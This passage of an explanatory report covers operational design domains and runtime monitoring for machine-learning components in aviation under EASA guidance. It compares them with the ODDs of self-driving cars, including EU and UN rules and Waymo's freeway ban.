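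The paper gives its results as shares of all images. They correspond to these detection and false-alarm rates:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| OoD | 20% | 19% |
| Features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, its two percentages would be equal. The ODD and OoD monitors were therefore barely better than chance at finding the network's mistakes, and only the feature monitor was clearly better. As the researchers emphasise, the monitors complement one another and together remove about half of the errors. But they also reject 41% of all images, and the error rate falls only from 20.2% for all images to 17.7% for those that remain. The researchers consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

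They then added artificial fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images. The OoD monitor rejected 96% of the wrong results, but also 94% of the correct ones. In the lightest fog, it rejected 37% of the wrong results and 41% of the correct ones. The feature monitor performed poorly on badly degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected only 6% of those errors. The researchers recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the feature monitor.

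An applicant may still have good reason to reject the foggy images. The network may be right on 71% of images in heavy fog, but nobody has shown that it meets its requirements there, and EXP-05 concerns the region where performance "is guaranteed". However, the applicant can't infer that the accepted images are safe. The monitors were simple and were tested on a small network with synthetic images, and better monitors may well separate errors from correct results more sharply.

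### The cost of false alarms

At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 18 false alarms a minute. The feature monitor's 8% rate would produce about 150.

Applicants would do better to measure false alarms per approach than per frame, because whatever sets off the alarm in one frame, such as an unusual pattern of fields, is usually still there in the next. A rate of 1% per frame could mean that 99 approaches have no alarm and the hundredth has one from start to finish. Waiting for several alarms in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent, in which case a given run of five frames would all be false alarms only once in 10 billion times.

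Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose the network fails on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor detects nine failures out of ten but gives a false alarm on 1% of good approaches. In 100,000 approaches, there would be 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. A pilot who finds that eleven alarms out of twelve are false will soon ignore them.

### Turning a written ODD into a monitor

Range checks, at least, are easy to automate. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, at DLR and Clausthal University of Technology, built a tool chain that converts an ODD into a monitor. An expert models the operating conditions in a graphical editor and selects the ODD's ranges. The editor exports these as a structured text file, and a second program translates each boundary into a trigger in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. Engineers can use the monitor to check stored flight logs or compile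 it to run on board.

One of the two test cases used a drone in place of an air taxi, with a network that detects people on the landing pad. Its ODD covered altitudes from 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll of up to 10° in either direction. The developer can also set warning limits inside the ODD, here at altitudes of 25 and 45 m, to trigger an alert before the aircraft leaves it. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* extends this idea with a learned monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

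The monitor's weak point is its link to the aircraft's data. The ODD gives height above the ground in metres, while the drone's log gives height above sea level in millimetres. An engineer has to match the names by hand and correct the units and the offset. In an example from Torens and colleagues, the limits of 20 and 50 m become 200 and 230 m. If the engineer gets the offset wrong, even a correctly working monitor will enforce the wrong ODD.

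The monitor found an altitude violation in the drone's logs. In the second case, a simulated Boeing 737, the researchers deliberately used the autopilot to push the aircraft out of its ODD and checked the logs. These tests show that the translation works, but they provide no false-alarm rate and can't show whether the ranges were right. The researchers also note that if a sensor fails, the system can no longer confirm that it is inside the ODD, so it can't safely use the network.

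*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of a broader monitor for the same air-taxi application. The monitor combines range checks and geofences with fixed limits on image quality, and it compares brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with the training distribution. The four image properties in the LARD test come from this monitor. The geofences kept the drone over a small part of an airfield, where the researchers could assume a uniform background. This is a practical way to handle conditions that are hard to measure, but it won't help a landing aid meant for hundreds of airports. The researchers concluded from the flights that such monitoring can support both performance and safety.

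### After an alert

An alert is useful only if something else can take over. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* describes the usual arrangement, in which a safety monitor activates a switch to a recovery function that returns the system to a safe state. This helps with certification because engineers can put most of their assurance effort into these three parts, which are simpler than the network. Most such designs monitor the behavior of the complex function, in this case the network. The DLR researchers also monitor its inputs, so that the system can switch before the network produces a bad output.

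The recovery function may be conventional software. Torens and colleagues cite a system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the centreline, and switches to another network or to a traditional controller when its monitor detects degraded performance. Another camera-based network would be a poor fallback for the landing aid if fog or a dirty lens caused the problem, since both would receive the same bad images.

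A blank display may be enough for a pilot flying by sight, but if an autopilot is following the guidance, the pilot has to take over or climb away. The time available depends on when the alert comes. A light aircraft approaching at 130 km/h takes nearly three minutes to fly the example ODD's 6 km, but only 14 seconds for the last 500 m. Taking several seconds to confirm a mismatch before alerting the pilot is therefore reasonable at the start of the approach but dangerous near the end.

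### Finding drift in recorded data

The developer freezes the model before approval, so any drift must come from outside the model. Airports repaint their markings, new customers fly in different weather, and cameras age. Under EXP-09, EASA asks the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The aircraft's operator can use the recordings in its safety management, and accident investigators need a copy that survives a crash. The applicant uses data from daily operations for a continuous safety assessment, and EASA gives the example of checking for drift from "the initial ODD assumptions".

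Available methods range from statistical tests to measures of the model's uncertainty, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications. For the landing aid, an engineer could compare each month's visibility, sun angle and brightness with the distributions in the ODD, counting approaches rather than frames. A rising number of low-confidence outputs inside the ODD may point to a novelty, but the engineer needs the images to identify it. A log of only the monitors' results would show that something changed at one airport in May, but not that the airport had covered its runway markings for roadworks.

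The response depends on what has changed. In the valley, haze was already in the ODD, so the applicant can recalculate the average error with the new frequencies and see whether 2.8% is still acceptable. If it isn't, the applicant can exclude hazy days or collect more hazy images and retrain. A dirty lens needs a new ODD parameter, a way to measure it, and data that cover it. Retraining also changes the features that some monitors depend on, so the applicant needs to set their thresholds again. In Issue 2's table of objectives for modified systems, EASA applies EXP-04 through EXP-09 to every type of change it lists.

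## How does this differ from the operational design domain of a self-driving car?

EASA took the term "operational design domain" (ODD) from the car industry, where the usual reference is J3016, SAE's standard on levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition, as quoted in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024), defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The definition's examples include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

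EASA adapted this definition but kept its core. In Issue 2, it describes the OD as the conditions under which a product or AI-based system is "specifically designed to function as intended". It also added a more detailed ODD for the constituent that contains the model. This ODD includes a distribution for each parameter and records how the ranges depend on one another.

Road engineers already knew about distributions and dependencies. Christensen and colleagues, for example, note that a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. But a carmaker can satisfy J3016's definition without recording distributions or dependencies. Someone deciding where a car may drive needs to know whether fog is allowed, while a team training a network also needs to know how often it occurs.

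### How carmakers describe the domain

J3016 defines the ODD but doesn't provide a full list of conditions to put in it. The British Standards Institution published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both arrange the conditions as a tree with three main branches:

- Scenery includes road types, lanes, junctions and tunnels, as well as temporary structures such as roadworks.
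- Environmental conditions include weather, dust and smoke, light, and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed.

The developer works through the tree and states what the ODD includes and excludes. The ODD for a motorway feature, for example, might include divided roads with lane markings and rain up to a certain rate, but exclude snow and toll plazas.

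Carmakers write these descriptions partly for outsiders. AVSC, an American industry consortium, wants them to be specific enough for customers, regulators and road operators. ASAM, a standards body developing a common format for ODDs, wants users to know a system's capabilities and limits so that they don't misuse it.

Testers then derive scenarios from the ODD. For the motorway feature, one scenario might be another car cutting in at night in the rain. The testers set ranges for the scenario's parameters, such as a gap of 5 to 30 m and rain of 1 to 10 mm an hour. Then they pick exact values, run the scenario in simulation or on a track, and check whether the self-driving car avoids a collision.

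Kaakai and colleagues contrast this scenario-based approach with their own data-centric one, in which the ODD is a region of parameter space and each recorded input is a point in it. The landing aid's developer checks how many images fall in each part of the region and whether the network finds the runway in them. The two approaches differ in emphasis, since aviation engineers also run scenarios, especially for collision avoidance. But a network that processes single frames has no behaviour over time for a scenario to test.

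### What the EU and UN rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) repeats J3016's definition almost word for word and applies it to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, but the car has to recognise them, detect when a condition is no longer met, and anticipate leaving the ODD. The conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area.

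When the car reaches a boundary, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop in the safest place possible. Its braking should normally not exceed 4 m/s². The manufacturer lists the operating restrictions in a manual for the owner, the transport operator and the authorities.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. A car that seems to leave its ODD because of a brief positioning error may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. The manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

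The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to one agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. That period was still open on 5 December, so the regulation was not yet in force. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists a guidance document on both texts for the forum's November session.

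The draft global regulation required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car that has reached its safe state should be fully stopped with the parking brake on.

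### The road ODD beside EASA's two domains

The following table sets the road ODD beside both of EASA's domains. The entries in the second row are illustrative.

| | Road ODD | EASA's OD | EASA's ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Driving system or feature | Whole AI-based system | Constituent containing the model |
| Typical entry | Motorways, no snow | Hard runways, daytime | Image brightness 40 to 220 |
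| Main readers | Regulators, operators, passengers | Pilots, operators, system engineers | Data and model developers, reviewers |
| On leaving it | Stop in a safe place | Monitoring, alerts and procedures | Other functions maintain the intended behaviour, if still inside the OD |

The ODD of a self-driving car is closer to EASA's OD than to EASA's ODD. The road ODD and the OD both describe a complete system in terms its users can understand, and specify where not to use it.

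An engineer who moves from cars to aircraft and submits a road-style ODD will therefore have written most of an OD, but EASA would still need an ODD in its own sense of the term. A regulator who asked an airline for the landing aid's ODD would get image statistics, which give little information about where the aircraft may fly.

The responses differ mainly because a car can stop. Braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 160 m. Stopping in a motorway lane has its own dangers, but road regulators can require every vehicle to respond this way. The light aircraft in the landing example approaches at the same speed but has to keep flying until it lands, so its closest equivalent to stopping is to climb away. EASA can't prescribe one response for every aircraft function. The applicant's safety assessment has to determine how severe the effects of each failure could be, from minor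 to catastrophic, and the mitigation depends on that severity.

The tolerance for brief errors in valet parking would also be hard to transfer to aviation, because an aircraft about to land can't wait to confirm its position the way a car at walking pace can.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

In November 2026, California narrowed the operational design domain of Waymo's self-driving cars by banning them from state freeways after failures. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had let its driverless cars use freeways in five of its 13 US operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280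 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incidents near a construction site caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars kept running on city streets.

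This was the year's second withdrawal. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after its cars drove on sections closed for construction, and began returning on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The company had worked on the problem before widening its domain again, but about three months later its cars entered another closure. A company can narrow a domain quickly, but it needs evidence that its fix works before it can safely widen the domain again.

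The DMV excluded freeways, although construction zones were the main problem. A rule that allowed freeways but not construction zones would have depended on the cars recognising construction zones, which they had just failed to do. A car can determine from its map whether it is on a freeway, so the boundary is easy to enforce. But it is crude, because it excludes many miles of ordinary freeway and still leaves the cars to deal with roadworks in the city.

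Under the EU regulation, a car may have to detect and respond to things such as roadworks and police officers inside its ODD. By that standard, the cars were still within their domain when they failed, and the DMV responded by making that domain smaller.

In EASA's terms, the DMV restricted an OD. It acted on the cars' behavior and didn't need to know which component was at fault. A camera network may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them and other software may have chosen the wrong path. An ODD for the network would help an investigator distinguish these cases by showing whether freeway closures were among its design conditions and how many images of them the developer had meant to collect.

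### Can anyone list every condition?

Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), doubt that developers can list everything that matters on the road. US government guidance from 2017 listed road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience of autonomous-vehicle projects, these other constraints were numerous and hard to identify without a lot of practice.

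Koopman and Fratrik therefore wrote a much longer list, which they still call "almost certainly incomplete". It covers the ODD, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and the management of faults. Developers have to consider combinations of entries, and either exclude each combination from the intended use or make sure the vehicle can handle it. The four headings have 8, 17, 4 and 21 entries, so taking one from each gives 11,424 combinations, and many entries contain a dozen conditions of their own.

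Developers also can't safely dismiss a combination as unlikely, because it will happen somewhere in a large fleet. If a fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, a situation that arises once in a million rides will occur about every two weeks.

Listing a condition also doesn't ensure that a car can handle it. Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list already included construction zones, and gave police traffic stops as an example of something rare that a developer might still count as in scope. Seven years later, Waymo's cars still mishandled a closure and a police operation. Koopman and Fratrik warn that getting every item right would not be enough to establish safety.

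This concern is arguably weaker in aviation. Runways have standard markings, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and a person oversees the system at Levels 1 and 2. Fleets are also smaller. If 1,000 aircraft with the landing aid each made two approaches a day, a situation that arises once in a million approaches would occur about every 500 days. EASA also provides for unexpected situations through onboard monitoring and continued checks in service.

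This reply is strongest for functions whose inputs are a few measured quantities. A collision avoidance network receives distances, speeds and angles, so a wheat field or harbour cannot appear in its inputs. But the ranges set for these quantities can still be wrong. In the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, the ODD stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off. If the developer never meant to exclude them, the mistake shows up only in operation, and the range has to be extended to Mach 0.5. An engineer can see that error in a flight log and correct it by changing one number.

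The reply is much weaker for functions that use a camera. Airports control the runway's markings but not the surrounding countryside, the shadows or a motorway that looks like a runway. Unforeseen conditions, such as a dirty lens, are also more likely. A small fleet encounters them less often, which exposes fewer passengers to them but means developers take longer to learn about them.

Longer lists would help somewhat. The 2019 list includes smashed insects on a sensor, and its authors expect many of the factors to apply beyond cars. A landing-aid developer who had read it could have included the dirty lens from the start.

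Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, think a longer list of conditions would not solve the underlying problem. People describe a domain in terms of rain, fog and road layouts, while a network learns from arrays of numbers, and the two may have difficulty with different conditions. In a photograph they show, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. No sensible weather limit would have excluded that scene. They argue that refining the human description will "at best" fill a few more gaps, and may make developers too confident.

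The test on LARD's runway images gives their argument some support. Being outside the ODD was a weak predictor of the network's errors, although an ODD that covered the weather might have predicted them better. But the network was right on most images in the heaviest fog, which a person writing the ODD would probably have excluded first.

Ryan and McDermid would use the human description to design the network, then examine the network to find out where it actually works. For the landing aid, a developer could vary the countryside, shadows and markings in test images, look for clusters of errors, and either exclude the conditions where they occur or protect the aircraft another way. The researchers are unsure how feasible this is. They also point out that retraining can substantially change the network's actual domain even if the written one stays the same, and that the safety measures built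 around it would then need updating.
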